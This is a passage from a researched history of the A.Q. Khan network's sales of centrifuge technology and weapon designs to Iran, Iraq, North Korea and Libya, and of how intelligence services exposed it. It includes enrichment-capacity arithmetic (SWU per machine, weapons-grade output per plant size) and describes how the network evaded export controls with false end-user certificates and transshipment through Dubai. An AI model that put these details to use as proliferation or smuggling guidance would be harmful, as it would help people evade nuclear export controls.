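As compensation, the network also gave Iran a full set of general drawings for the P-2 at a meeting in Dubai in 1996, according to both Iran and key members of the network. Here too Iran had changed its story. In 2005 it had dated the drawings to 1994 or 1995 and maintained that it never discussed the P-2 design at the meetings of 1996–1999.

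In 2006 Tahir told the IAEA that the network had sent Iran three complete P-2 machines in 1997. The IISS dossier, published in spring 2007, took this claim seriously, and Tertrais also mentions the machines as a possibility. But in November 2007 the IAEA reported that it had no credible evidence that Iran acquired any P-2 machines or components in this period, and that it could not substantiate an earlier indication that Iran had.

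How much Iran paid is also unclear, because sources give the same figure, $3 million, for both sales. Iran paid $3 million in Swiss francs to Khan's agent in Dubai in 1987, according to a book by the journalist Gordon Corera cited in *Rafsanjani wanted Benazir to clear $6bn nuclear deal* (Klasra, 2007). In the Malaysian police report, reproduced by Iran Watch, Tahir says that Iran paid about $3 million in UAE dirhams for the two containers in the mid-1990s, and that the money arrived in two briefcases.

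The IISS dossier gives a separate $3 million payment for each sale. This is probably right, because the currencies differ and one payment was for a few sample components while the other was for two containers. The later payment has better support because Tahir arranged the shipment himself. It may not have been the whole price, since the IISS calls it an initial payment and says the total is unknown. If both figures are correct, Iran paid at least $6 million.

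### The offer to Iraq

In October 1990 a man who said he represented Khan approached Iraqi intelligence. UN inspectors learned of this only in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected and they found a large collection of documents at his farm. According to the main memo, dated 6 October (translation in Wilson Center 1990), Khan was willing to provide designs for a nuclear bomb, help Iraq enrich uranium, and obtain materials from Western Europe through a company he owned in Dubai.

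The middleman, who is believed to have used the name Malik, wanted $5 million in advance and a 10% commission on purchases. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Khan's Bomb Offer to Saddam's Iraq*, his written proposal set out how Iraq could have a weapon in three years. Another memo, quoted in The Day's *Saddam weighed nuclear 'package' deal* (2010), suggested that "two to three Pakistani scientists could be persuaded to resign" and work in Iraq, which would have given the country access to their tacit knowledge.

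The head of Iraq's weapons programme, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was interested but had good reason to warn that Western intelligence might be setting a trap. Iraq had invaded Kuwait two months earlier and was under a UN embargo, and an American-led coalition was preparing for war. A stranger was offering exactly what Iraq's weapons scientists needed, but Khan himself could not come to a meeting because of the international tension. The middleman proposed meeting another intermediary in Greece instead.

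Jafar's programme, which mainly wanted help with weapon design, advised the intelligence service to ask for a sample. The war began in January 1991, and the programme's former leaders later told inspectors that no sample had arrived.

Khan and the Pakistani government denied making the offer. Iran Watch's *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* notes that the documents' authenticity was still in doubt in 2004. The IAEA could not settle this through interviews because everyone involved had died or refused to talk. Its officials were nevertheless convinced that the offer was genuine and that Iraq had not asked for it. Libya's later admission that it had received a weapon design from the network makes the offer easier to believe.

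### Centrifuges for North Korea

Khan's foreign associates had no known part in the North Korean transfers. Pakistan was already buying missiles from North Korea, and Khan's laboratory was at the centre of that trade.

Pakistan wanted a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead deep into India. In 1992 Pakistani officials went to North Korea to see a prototype of the No-dong, which has a range of 1,000–1,500 km. Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto visited Pyongyang in December 1993, and in November 1995 the two countries apparently agreed on a sale of 12–25 missiles. KRL developed its own version of the No-dong, the Ghauri, and tested it in 1998. Khan had a personal stake in the project because KRL was competing with the Atomic Energy Commission, which was working on a solid-fuel missile. The Ghauri was ready a year earlier than the Commission's missile.

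The centrifuges seem to have gone to North Korea between 1997 and 1999, with other transfers continuing until about 2002. The most detailed account is in Musharraf's 2006 memoirs. He writes that Khan sent "nearly two dozen" P-1 and P-2 machines, along with a flow meter and special oils, and that North Koreans received coaching and visited secret centrifuge plants. A year earlier Musharraf had said "probably a dozen", and previous reports of Khan's confession had mentioned only P-1s. Western governments put the number at about 20. These were far too few to make material for a bomb, but North Korea could use them as models for its own. Khan also reportedly provided a list of suppliers, as he had for Iran.

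There is little independent evidence for any of this. Musharraf's figures come from Pakistan's own investigation of Khan, whom outsiders could not question. Albright and Hinderstein wrote in 2006 that little was known about who arranged the deals or where and when the main meetings took place. North Korea was still denying at the time that it had a centrifuge programme. Satellite images show Pakistani military aircraft in Pyongyang, but they could have been collecting missiles. In 2000 Pakistani intelligence searched a chartered plane bound for North Korea after a foreign service warned of "irregular cargo". The officers found nothing, apparently because someone had tipped Khan off.

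Many analysts believe that Pakistan paid North Korea for missiles with centrifuge technology. A senior North Korean defector, Hwang Jang Yop, said that the two countries agreed on such an exchange in the summer of 1996. Pakistan was short of money that year, with foreign reserves equal to about three weeks of imports. Pakistani governments have always said that they paid in cash, $210 million in all.

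The IISS dossier finds this price low compared with what Saudi Arabia reportedly paid for Chinese missiles, but in line with estimates for other North Korean models. Pakistan could also have afforded it, since it imported $819 million worth of arms in 1995–96. The missiles therefore do not prove a barter. Tertrais suggests that Pakistan may have paid cash at first and switched to nuclear technology when its reserves ran low. When the IISS wrote, no payment from North Korea to Khan or his associates had come to light. Pakistan would have had good reason to publicise one, since it would have supported the claim that Khan was acting for himself.

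### Who approved the sales

The lesson this case offers about denial depends on whether Pakistan's government approved the sales. If Khan acted without the government's knowledge, Pakistan failed to control its own laboratory, and audits or searches of outgoing cargo might have stopped him. If officials suspected him and chose not to investigate, such checks would have helped only if someone was prepared to act on the results. If the government approved a sale, the transfer was national policy rather than a failure of Pakistan's controls, and only other countries could have prevented it, by pressuring Pakistan or intercepting the goods.

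Pakistan's official account is that Khan was a rogue scientist. In his televised confession, he said the activities were "invariably initiated at my behest" (Clary 2004, *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart*). In a later thesis, *The A.Q.Khan network* (2005), Clary concludes that Khan was "largely a rogue actor outside of state oversight". He argues that the sales were too dangerous for Pakistan and brought it too little, whereas Khan and his associates clearly profited. In a passage quoted by Dawn, he points to bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland.

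This argument works well for Iraq. Pakistan had nothing obvious to gain from arming a country that was about to fight a coalition Pakistan had joined, and Iraqi intelligence thought the motive was money. The argument is weaker for North Korea, which was supplying missiles that the Pakistani army badly wanted. Clary writes that there is "no proof" that the state knew of the transfers, but Pakistan controlled most of the evidence. One of his thesis advisers was Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier. This connection may have helped Clary explain how the laboratories worked, but it may also have brought him closer to the army's view of events.

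There is considerable evidence that officials ignored warnings about Khan. In 1989 Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI, reported suspicious activities by Khan to Zia's successor, President Ghulam Ishaq Khan (no relation), who only told him to be careful. In the 1990s the army asked about KRL's purchases but learned nothing useful. The ISI looked into Khan's finances in 1998–99, but no action followed. Musharraf writes that in early 1999 he discovered that North Korean nuclear experts had received secret briefings at KRL while posing as missile engineers. He summoned Khan, who denied it, and the matter apparently went no further.

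Officials had reasons not to press Khan. He was producing what Pakistan needed for its bomb, and his work depended on smuggling, which required secret meetings with foreign traders. Between Zia's death in 1988 and Musharraf's coup in 1999, the president, the prime minister and the army chief shared power, and none of them fully controlled the nuclear programme. Peter Lavoy and Feroz Hassan Khan, whom Tertrais quotes, argue that A.Q. Khan needed "to convince only one of the centers of power" that a sale was in Pakistan's interest. If so, a sale could have had one leader's approval without being government policy.

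### The case for state policy

The strongest suspicions concern General Mirza Aslam Beg, who became vice chief of the army in 1987 and was its chief from August 1988 to August 1991. Beg wanted an alliance with Iran against American influence. Henry Rowen, a former American defence official, says that in January 1990 Beg threatened to share military nuclear technology with Iran if Washington stopped selling arms to Pakistan. Benazir Bhutto says Iran's president, Hashemi Rafsanjani, told her in 1989 that the Pakistani military had offered his country nuclear technology. She says she did not approve. Beg confirms there were serious talks but denies authorising any transfer.

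In 1991 the talks reportedly led to an agreement to exchange nuclear technology for oil and, by Beg's account, conventional weapons. Robert Oakley, then the American ambassador in Islamabad, said that President Ishaq Khan and Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif told Rafsanjani that Pakistan would not carry it out.

All this shows that parts of the state were willing to help Iran, but it does not fit the known sales very well. The officials involved mention offers of between $4 billion and $12 billion, while the network collected $3 million at a time. The dates don't match either. The first sale was in 1987 under Zia, who opposed selling to Iran, and the second began two years after Beg had retired. If Iran is telling the truth about having no contact with the network in between, it bought nothing from Khan while Beg was army chief. Beg could still have encouraged the first sale. Tertrais thinks that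 Beg, as vice chief, was effectively running the army because Zia was busy being president. But the IISS found no evidence that anyone had given Khan a clear order to supply Iran.

In *Exporting the Bomb*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that states are more likely to export nuclear technology when they have little military power over the recipient, when both face a common enemy, and when they don't depend on a superpower that could restrain them. Pakistan came closer to meeting the last condition in October 1990, when the United States cut off aid over its bomb programme. Beg also thought of America as a common enemy. But the first sale to Iran took place while Pakistan was still receiving American aid. The theory also explains only why a government might want to export, so it can't be used to identify who in Pakistan made the decision. Simon Henderson, a writer on Pakistan's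 programme, sees a consistent policy of first bartering with China and North Korea, then exporting to Muslim countries to blackmail the United States.

Khan's sales to North Korea are the most likely to have had official approval. Pakistan's army was closely involved in the missile trade with North Korea, and military aircraft probably carried at least some of the centrifuges. Khan reportedly claimed that three successive army chiefs, Abdul Waheed, Jehangir Karamat and Musharraf, knew about his nuclear dealings with Pyongyang. Tertrais thinks Karamat in particular may have played an important part. Karamat visited North Korea in 1997, while he was army chief, and was on good terms with Khan.

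Current and former officers strongly deny that the army knew. In 1996 Karamat ordered an investigation of KRL's purchases and finances, which counts in his favour, but the country's political leaders soon dropped it. An army chief's visit to North Korea could easily have been about missiles. The IISS still doubts that Khan would have traded the technology without the army's approval, given how firmly the army controlled nuclear policy. It is reasonable to infer that the army approved, but no published order or payment record confirms it.

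Khan's statements are weak evidence, because he later retracted his confession. Even during the investigation, he reportedly said that Beg had authorised the transfers to Iran and that General Imtiaz Ali, an adviser to Benazir Bhutto, had encouraged them. The Pakistani government accepts that Ali and the Bhutto family's dentist, Zafar Niazi, played a role, but both men are dead, which Tertrais calls convenient.

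Critics also point to an official advertisement for nuclear exports that appeared in 2000. It suggests that some officials saw nothing wrong with selling nuclear equipment, but it does not show that anyone had approved Khan's deals. The government was inviting orders openly, while Khan was selling in secret through Dubai. The Brown Political Review, an American student magazine, nevertheless takes the advertisement as proof that the government "must have been involved on some level".

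Tertrais concludes that the exports were partly Khan's initiative and partly state policy, in proportions that varied by customer. This fits the evidence better than either explanation alone. Khan probably acted alone in approaching Iraq. Some of his superiors wanted to help Iran, and he may have felt that this protected him when he sold to it. It is hard to believe that the army knew nothing about the sales to North Korea. A Congressional Research Service report, *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission*, leaves the question open and refers to Khan's role "whether with or without official involvement".

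### Khan's removal in 2001

After Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, it no longer had to hide that it had them. Musharraf took power in October 1999 and brought the laboratories under closer control. Khan openly objected to the new rules. In the autumn of 2000, the ISI followed him to Dubai. When Musharraf asked for an explanation, Khan complained about the surveillance, gave false excuses and kept travelling. He responded the same way when Musharraf asked about a plane landing at Zahedan, an Iranian city near the Pakistani border. According to Henderson, Musharraf later said that a trip by Khan to Iran had been about short-range missiles.

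In March 2001 Musharraf removed Khan from KRL. Some American officials say Washington had asked for this, while Musharraf presents it as his own decision. Both accounts could be true, since Pakistan needed Western help and Musharraf had his own worries about Khan's finances. In public Musharraf treated Khan as a hero. At the laboratory's 25th anniversary that year, he called Khan's work a "unique national success story", according to *Nuclear Proliferation from Pakistan* (Sethi, 2017).

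Khan also became a special adviser to Musharraf, a post he kept until 31 January 2004, and he continued to travel. Tertrais suspects that Pakistan still needed him because he knew how to work the network that supplied its own programme. Shipments to Libya continued after his removal from KRL.

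## The order for a complete plant from Libya, 1984–2003

Unlike Iran and North Korea, Libya had few engineers who could build on drawings and sample machines, and it eventually ordered a complete enrichment plant. The fullest account of its dealings with Khan is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), which extends and corrects two similarly titled reports from May and August 2004.

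### An offer refused and a purchase regretted

Libya's nuclear programme began in 1973, and its research reactor came from the Soviet Union. Libya later confirmed to the IAEA that it had wanted a nuclear weapon from the mid-1980s. In the early 1980s it hired a European expert to help its technicians develop a centrifuge. The expert stayed until 1992, but by Libya's account the team never got a centrifuge to work.

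Khan met a senior Libyan official in January 1984. He described the ways to acquire nuclear material and what a country would need for them, and he offered to sell centrifuge technology. The official thought Libya lacked the necessary people and industry, and Libya declined. This was three years before the first sale to Iran. It was also before KRL had many surplus P-1s, so the surplus cannot fully explain why Khan began to export. The IISS dossier, which stresses the surplus, came out before the IAEA made this meeting public.

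Libya also bought a modular uranium-processing plant from a Japanese company through another intermediary. The plant arrived without assembly instructions and never operated. The same intermediary supplied microfiches with designs for other facilities, including one for separating plutonium. Engineers who had drawn up the designs told the IAEA they knew only that the work was secret and that the climate was "hot and dry". In *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, Crail reports that a senior official close to the agency confirmed that the design companies were German.

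Khan's contacts with Libya resumed in late 1989 through a different official and led to an agreement. In January 1991 the network delivered some L-1 design documents and components, but no complete machine. The next month Libya set up a scientific committee to assess them, and the authorities decided the information was not worth what they had paid.

Libya also told the IAEA that the UN embargo of 1992 kept the deal from going further. Crail mentions only the disappointment. Both reasons may be true, but the embargo better explains why much of the equipment Libya had ordered was still in storage in Dubai. Some of that equipment later went to Iran. Libya has few documents from this period, but Iranian scientists had seen the equipment in Dubai, and their statements helped the IAEA check Libya's account.

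### Second-hand machines

In July 1995 Libya decided to revive its programme and went back to the network. Tahir told the Malaysian police about a meeting in Istanbul in 1997 and later ones in Casablanca and Dubai. He and Khan attended for the network, and Mohamad Matuq Mohamad led the Libyan side. According to Bonner and Smith (2004), in *Pakistani Said to Have Given Libya Uranium*, the Libyan leader of the talks was probably Matuq Mohamad Matuq, the deputy prime minister in charge of the nuclear programme.

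In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled L-1s and parts for 200 more. These were old Pakistani machines, and at least one casing had been in service until 1987. Inspectors found particles of enriched uranium on some of the equipment. After Pakistan sent the IAEA centrifuge components for comparison in 2005, the agency accepted that the particles had come with the imported goods.

The 200 sets of parts from Pakistan lacked rotors and magnets, so Libya depended on the network to find these elsewhere. Libya says it had successfully tested a single machine by October 2000, three years after the delivery. It then began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, 92 in all. The 20 assembled centrifuges were too few to fill even the two smaller cascades. None of the three cascades was complete in April 2002, when Libya decided to move the equipment for security reasons.

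### Ten thousand new ones

Two L-2 centrifuges arrived in September 2000, and Pakistan later confirmed the shipment to the IAEA. Libya then ordered 5,000 and later raised the number to 10,000. It also ordered everything needed to run them, including piping, vacuum equipment and the stations that feed in the gas and draw off the product.

Albright and Hinderstein date the order to the late 1990s, while the IAEA places it after the two samples arrived. South African records suggest that the network was at least preparing for it before then. South Africa's National Prosecuting Authority (2007) reports that Wisser pleaded guilty to having systems made for the Libyan plant "between 1999 and 2003". Libya may have agreed to the plant in principle before seeing the samples and settled the number of machines afterwards.

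Each L-2 does 5–6 SWU a year, and it takes about 200 SWU to make a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. A plant with ten thousand L-2s would therefore do at least 50,000 SWU a year, enough for 250 kg. The table repeats this calculation for the other numbers of machines in accounts of the Libyan programme, assuming 2–3 SWU a year for each L-1.

| Machines | SWU a year | Weapons-grade uranium a year |
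|---|---|---|
| 20 L-1s (delivered assembled) | 40–60 | 0.2–0.3 kg |
| 220 L-1s (including those delivered as parts) | 440–660 | 2–3 kg |
| 1,000 L-2s | 5,000–6,000 | 25–30 kg |
| 5,000 L-2s (first order) | 25,000–30,000 | 125–150 kg |
| 10,000 L-2s (final order) | 50,000–60,000 | 250–300 kg |

Estimates of this kind often allow 25 kg for one weapon. On that basis, the full plant could have supplied ten to twelve weapons a year if every machine had arrived, worked and run all year. Albright and Hinderstein estimated "more than 10", and experts told Bonner and Smith "about 10". The 220 L-1s would have needed eight to eleven years to make enough for a single weapon, so they were useful mainly for practice.

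### A million parts

Pakistan had old P-1s to spare but was using its P-2s, so the network decided to have Libya's L-2s made outside Pakistan. Each L-2 has roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts.

Khan and Tahir dealt with the Libyans, and Tahir handled most of the money. Under them, Lerch arranged supplies from South Africa, and Urs Tinner ran production in Malaysia. Tahir named two Turkish businessmen, Gunas Jireh and Selim Alguadis, as suppliers of motors and electrical equipment. The IAEA lists 13 countries where companies or other entities made or shipped goods for the L-2 order: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

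A single part could pass through several countries. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, obtained hundreds of papers from Bikar Metal Asia, a metal dealer in Singapore with a German parent company. It published some of them in *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010). A delivery note from November 2001 shows that the Malaysian company that became SCOPE bought partly machined aluminium for motor housings and had it sent to Switzerland. A Swiss firm finished the housings and shipped them to Turkey, where another part of the network fitted the motors. The aluminium for the whole order came from suppliers in Europe and Russia.

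SCOPE was a small business for such an order, with a permanent staff of about 30 at its factory in Shah Alam. Tahir had first planned to make the components in Turkey with Jireh, but in 2001 he took the work to Malaysia. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million), and the raw material was 300 tonnes of aluminium. SCOPE sent its products to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

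According to Dawn, workshops sent goods to Dubai with false end-user certificates, the documents in which a buyer declares who will use them. The network repackaged the goods there and sent them on to Libya. This broke the paper trail between the factory and the real customer. One delivery note from August 2002 was made out to Gulf Technical Industries, a company linked to Griffin, but the consignment went to a different Dubai firm on Urs Tinner's instructions.

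The police inventory of the five containers from the BBC China adds up to 25,442 aluminium parts of nine types, which matches the 25,000 reported by the Taipei Times (2008). This is only about 2.5% of a million, but the parts included 2,208 outer casings, enough for more than a fifth of the machines Libya had ordered. SCOPE was therefore making its parts in large quantities, though they were only a small part of each centrifuge.

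### Pipework from South Africa

The network also needed equipment to connect the centrifuges and move gas through them. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* describes how the network found a manufacturer. In late 1999 Wisser went to a dinner in Dubai where Lerch and Tahir were also guests. Tahir asked whether Wisser's company could make "certain pipe work systems" and offered a commission of about $1 million for finding someone who could. According to Wisser, Tahir said the pipes were for a refinery in the Emirates. Wisser told the police he "couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that."

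Wisser was going through an expensive divorce and wanted the money. He took the job to Johan Meyer, whose company Tradefin had a factory at Vanderbijlpark, south of Johannesburg. Both men had worked for South Africa's apartheid-era nuclear programme, which left the country with engineers who could read such drawings. When Wisser brought Meyer to Dubai, Tahir refused to meet him and asked Wisser to pass on messages and payment requests by telephone.

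The drawings came from Pakistan in a stack about 18 inches high that Meyer called "the beast". They were so poor that Wisser lent Meyer an engineer, Daniel Geiges, to refine them. The network had the designs for this part of the plant, but still needed someone with experience to make them usable. The finished system was two storeys high and weighed 200 tonnes. Tradefin tested it, took it apart and packed it into 11 containers in the order the Libyans would need to unpack them.

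Sources disagree about how many centrifuges the system was for. The Los Angeles Times gives 1,000 and adds that they could have made enough material for several bombs a year. But 1,000 L-2s would have made enough for about one. The prosecutors' charge sheet gives 5,832, according to the Mail & Guardian's *SA's nuclear bazaar*, which fits better with Libya's first order for 5,000. Libya told the IAEA that its engineers, on a training visit to an African country, had studied a set of equipment for all 10,000 machines. This was presumably the Tradefin system, but the Libyans may have been describing what they had ordered rather than what they saw.

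The charge sheet dates a Libyan inspection to June 2002. Wisser remembered two visitors in May 2003 who claimed to be Egyptian and spent a week testing the plant. There may have been two visits, or one of the dates may be wrong.

The network planned to ship the containers out of the country through Mozambique. It prepared a false contract, signed by "Professor Tahir", for a water treatment plant in Jordan. But the shipping instructions never came, and the containers were still at the factory when police raided it in September 2004.

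### The missing rotors

The rotor, the part that spins, is the hardest to make. The network planned to have Tradefin produce rotors as well, and in November 2000 it sent a specialised machine tool from Dubai to South Africa to make them. Meyer's lawyer said the company dropped this work because it could not get the right steel in South Africa. The machine went back to Dubai in December 2001 and eventually to Libya, where American investigators found it.

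The network had trouble finding another workshop to make the L-2's rotors and the flexible steel parts that go with them, according to Dawn. No published account names a company that agreed to make them.

The solution may have been to make them in Libya. Along with the centrifuges, Libya ordered a factory for centrifuge parts, called Workshop 1001, at Janzour near Tripoli. It was meant to replace broken machines and build extra ones after the first 10,000, but Tahir described it as a place to make components that Libya could not get from abroad. Libya also held a large stock of the steel used for L-2 rotors, and it now had the machine tool from South Africa. This suggests that the workshop would have had to fill the gap in the original order, though no published plan confirms it.

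Most of the workshop's equipment came from or through Spain and Italy. Some of it was not on the control lists for nuclear-related goods but was still good enough, because the network also supplied detailed manufacturing instructions for nearly every part. According to Tahir, Griffin sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain twice to learn to operate a lathe. Griffin and his son Paul have denied any dealings with Libya or with nuclear equipment.

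Other courses, held in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, covered subjects such as welding, power systems and quality control. But Libya told the IAEA that its staff had received no practical training in assembling or running a centrifuge. They would still have needed the network's help with that tacit knowledge after the plant arrived.

### What the suppliers knew

A spokesperson for SCOPE's parent group said that SCOPE had sold the parts "in good faith" to Gulf Technical Industries for use in the oil and gas industry, according to Energy News Bulletin. But the Malaysian police found that all four shipments had gone to another Dubai firm, Aryash Trading Company. SCOPE's managers seem to have paid little attention to who their customer was, though the discrepancy does not prove that they knew the parts were for Libya.

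Urs Tinner tried to keep the staff from learning more. He took back his drawings whenever a part was finished and erased the files from the factory's computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file.

His brother Marco said that Urs had no information about the end user, which is very hard to believe. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology* (Albright, 2023) draws on court records of a Swiss family who had received extensive technical help from the Khan network and gave the Libyan programme centrifuge data and technical training. The summary does not name the family, but the description fits the Tinners, the only Swiss family known to have worked for the network. Urs Tinner also took care over quality. In early 2002 SCOPE complained to the dealer, Bikar, about defects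 in some of the aluminium tubes, and Bikar asked its own supplier for a discount on about 20% of them.

Bikar's papers also contradict part of the police's defence of SCOPE. The police wrote that the aluminium gave no cause for suspicion because it was not a controlled material. But an invoice from June 2002 includes tubes for L-1 rotors, of a kind that usually needs an export licence. According to the institute that published the invoice, another Malaysian company near SCOPE turned the tubes into rotors. This is probably how the network meant to complete the 200 sets of L-1 parts that had arrived without rotors. The police may be right that no factory in Malaysia could make a complete centrifuge, but Malaysia's part in the order was larger than they described.

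The South Africans knew more. Meyer admitted in a sworn statement that he was building a system for a nuclear plant. His lawyer said Meyer did not know which country it was for and had asked the visiting inspectors without getting an answer. Meyer did not try to hide the work from other visitors to his factory.

Wisser's explanations changed. He and Geiges at first said they thought the equipment was for water purification, which a magistrate said lacked "the ring of truth". According to DW, they soon realised that the drawings were for an enrichment plant, but Wisser said he believed the client was Pakistan and did not suspect Libya until mid-2003. This last claim has some support. Prosecutors alleged that his company had arranged a similar job for Pakistan in the late 1980s, and he told German police that Meyer had been alarmed when a payment arrived from Libya in 2003. Even if the claim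 is true, Wisser was hardly innocent, because he thought he was supplying Pakistan's bomb programme.

The network could therefore use people with very different levels of knowledge. SCOPE's machinists could work from drawings of single parts without understanding them, so Tahir could rely on a cover story. The pipework was a whole system that only someone who recognised it could build, so for that job the network needed contractors who would not insist on knowing where it was going.

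### The uranium gas

The UF6 came in three cylinders. Two small ones, holding about 25 kg each, arrived with the sample L-2s in September 2000, and a large one followed in February 2001. Tahir told the police that Khan had told him about a shipment by air from Pakistan in 2001, but he could not remember the airline. The IAEA compared impurities in the gas with its records of similar materials but found no match that would identify the source.

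The IAEA completed its analysis of this delivery that June and found that the large cylinder and one small cylinder held natural uranium. The other small cylinder held depleted uranium, which contains even less uranium-235. Early press reports had made the delivery sound more dangerous than it was. Bonner and Smith described the uranium as partly enriched and quoted experts who thought it was enough for one small bomb.

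Two tonnes of UF6 contain about 1.35 tonnes of uranium. At the World Nuclear Association's rate of 5.6 kg of weapons-grade material per tonne of uranium, they would have yielded less than 8 kg, about a third of the amount usually assumed necessary for one weapon. The gas was suitable for testing centrifuges, but the finished plant would have used it up in less than two weeks. Even the 20 tonnes Libya had first wanted would have lasted only about four months.

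Libya's stock of concentrate contained 1,587 tonnes of uranium, enough, once converted to UF6 gas, to supply 10,000 L-2 centrifuges for about 35 years. In 1995 its scientists asked the government for equipment that could make 15–30 tonnes of the gas a year, but never got it. Albright and Hinderstein write that the network had also promised Libya the ability to make UF6.

### Drawings and weapon documents

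Libya received its centrifuge documents on paper and on computer disks. In January 2004 it gave inspectors one L-2 drawing, one L-1 diagram and some other papers. Later it handed over two compact disks with sets of drawings for both machines and instructions for assembling and testing them. It also gave them a hard drive with a promotional film about a nuclear laboratory in the supplier country.

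In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also supplied documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. Libya reportedly gave them to inspectors in two plastic shopping bags from a Pakistani clothing shop. The documents described an old Chinese warhead and went far beyond anything public. The set was not quite complete, so Libya would have had to ask the network for more or do development work itself. The warhead was also too big for Libya's missiles, which suggests that the network was selling a design it already had rather than choosing one for Libya.

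Libya said that it had never worked on the design or even checked whether it was credible. In May 2004 the IAEA called this "surprising", given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment. Inspectors then visited military workshops and research institutes, including some connected with missiles. By 2008 they had found no sign of weapons work and had concluded that Libya could not make the components. The agency cautiously described Libya's account as "not inconsistent" with its findings. It could not verify Libya's claim that it had received the weapon documents only on paper, and inspectors cannot establish that nobody copied a government's papers before it handed them over.

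### What Libya paid

The Los Angeles Times reported that Libya's disclosures indicated it had paid about $100 million over ten years for the network's goods and designs. Tahir told German investigators that he had handled $85 million. Both figures could be right if some of the money went directly to Khan or others. Neither account supports the figure of $200 million that also circulates. Libya gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments, but the agency's 2008 report does not include a total.

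The known manufacturing contracts were much smaller. SCOPE's order was worth $3.4 million. Wisser said Meyer received 38 million rand, about $6 million, although a South African official valued the Tradefin equipment at $33 million. German investigators suspected that Wisser's commission was up to ten times the million he admitted to. These sums exclude the suppliers in Turkey, Switzerland and elsewhere, but they suggest that the intermediaries kept much of Libya's money.

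### What had arrived by December 2003

When Libya renounced its programme, it had not finished the L-1 cascades it had begun and had enriched no uranium. It had most of the equipment for Workshop 1001 but no rotors for the L-2s. Inspectors who examined the L-2 parts in January 2004 found them in unopened boxes. The authorities who seized five containers of L-2 parts from the BBC China had missed a sixth, which reached Libya that March, and Libya reported it to the IAEA.

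## How the network was exposed, 2000–2004

When the first parts for Libya's 10,000 centrifuges arrived in December 2002, British and American intelligence had been following the deal for more than two years without trying to stop it. Two events early in 2003 also helped expose the network. Inspectors in Iran recognised a design from Urenco, and Libya offered to talk about its weapons.

### Sources inside the network

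During the 1990s the British picked up occasional clues that Khan was discussing sales abroad. In April 2000 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British government, noted evidence linking him to supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, thought to be Libya. By September it reported that the network was expanding to mass-produce parts for large cascades. Libya received its two sample L-2s that month, so the September report supports the South African evidence that work on the big order began before Libya had seen the machine. In March 2002 the committee concluded that Khan was running the business through associates in Dubai and had production in Malaysia.

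The network was exposed late, given how long European services had been watching its traders. In *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), a Carnegie Council talk about his book on Khan, BBC correspondent Gordon Corera says European authorities monitored the traders' phones and order books. One trader told him he knew that every deal he did with Khan was watched. Corera thinks the authorities should have noticed when these men began to supply countries other than Pakistan.

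At the CIA, Tenet kept the operation so secret that he often briefed only the president. The agency's best-known source is Urs Tinner, who ran production at SCOPE, the Malaysian factory. According to Dawn, The New York Times reported that the CIA recruited him in 2000 and that he later brought in his father and brother. The Institute for Science and International Security (2008) thinks the agency put pressure on the family later, most likely in 2003. Swissinfo reports that a Swiss parliamentary committee established that six CIA agents approached Urs's brother, Marco, on 21 June 2003 with what they said was a search warrant and got him to cooperate.

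That date fits both versions, since Urs could have been working for the agency long before it approached his brother. If the newspaper is right, Urs was already working for the CIA when he started at SCOPE in April 2002, and the agency could have followed the production of parts from the beginning. If the institute is right, he worked for the CIA only during the last months. The British knew about the Malaysian production a month before Urs arrived there, so they had either another source or an early report from him. The files that the Swiss government destroyed might have helped settle which version is right. They documented the family's business dealings, according to The Tech's *At U.S. Prodding, Switzerland Destroyed Kahn Network Data* (2008).

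The institute writes that the Tinners gave the CIA centrifuge components they had not yet sent to Libya, but apparently did not mention nuclear weapon designs in their possession. Arms Control Wonk's *Tinner Talks* (2009) reports that Urs said he sabotaged equipment and tipped off American intelligence about the BBC China. He was still a suspect at the time, and a claim of sabotage would help his defense in court.

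James Lawler, a former CIA officer who led operations against the network, gave interviews in November 2025. According to The Tribune, he said he had worked first on Iran and then entirely on Khan. He said other parts of American intelligence handled North Korea, where access was much harder. This may be one reason so much more has come out about the Libyan deal than about the North Korean one.

### A familiar machine at Natanz

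In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors first entered it in February 2003. By Corera's account, they walked past a single centrifuge in a glass box and into a hall where a cascade was already set up. A larger hall nearby had room for about 50,000 machines. When Olli Heinonen, a Finnish inspector, asked his escort how Iran had managed it, the escort replied, "With information off the Internet."

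Trevor Edwards, a British inspector who had worked at Urenco in the early 1970s, at the same time as Khan, recognised the machine. Corera says it matched the old models to the millimetre. Nobody could confirm that from memory after nearly thirty years, but Edwards was right that the design came from Urenco.

His discovery pointed to Khan without revealing anything about the spies in the network. But Iran's last known contact with the network was in 1999, so the inspectors had found an old sale, not the order that SCOPE was then filling for Libya. The design was also originally Urenco's, so it could have reached Iran another way. On 31 December 2003 an American official was still telling reporters that the technology had been "stolen years ago from Urenco" and that there was a black market in it. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* adds that officials insisted the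 parts seized on their way to Libya had not come from Pakistan. The parts had come from Malaysia, though their design came from Pakistan.

### Watching and waiting

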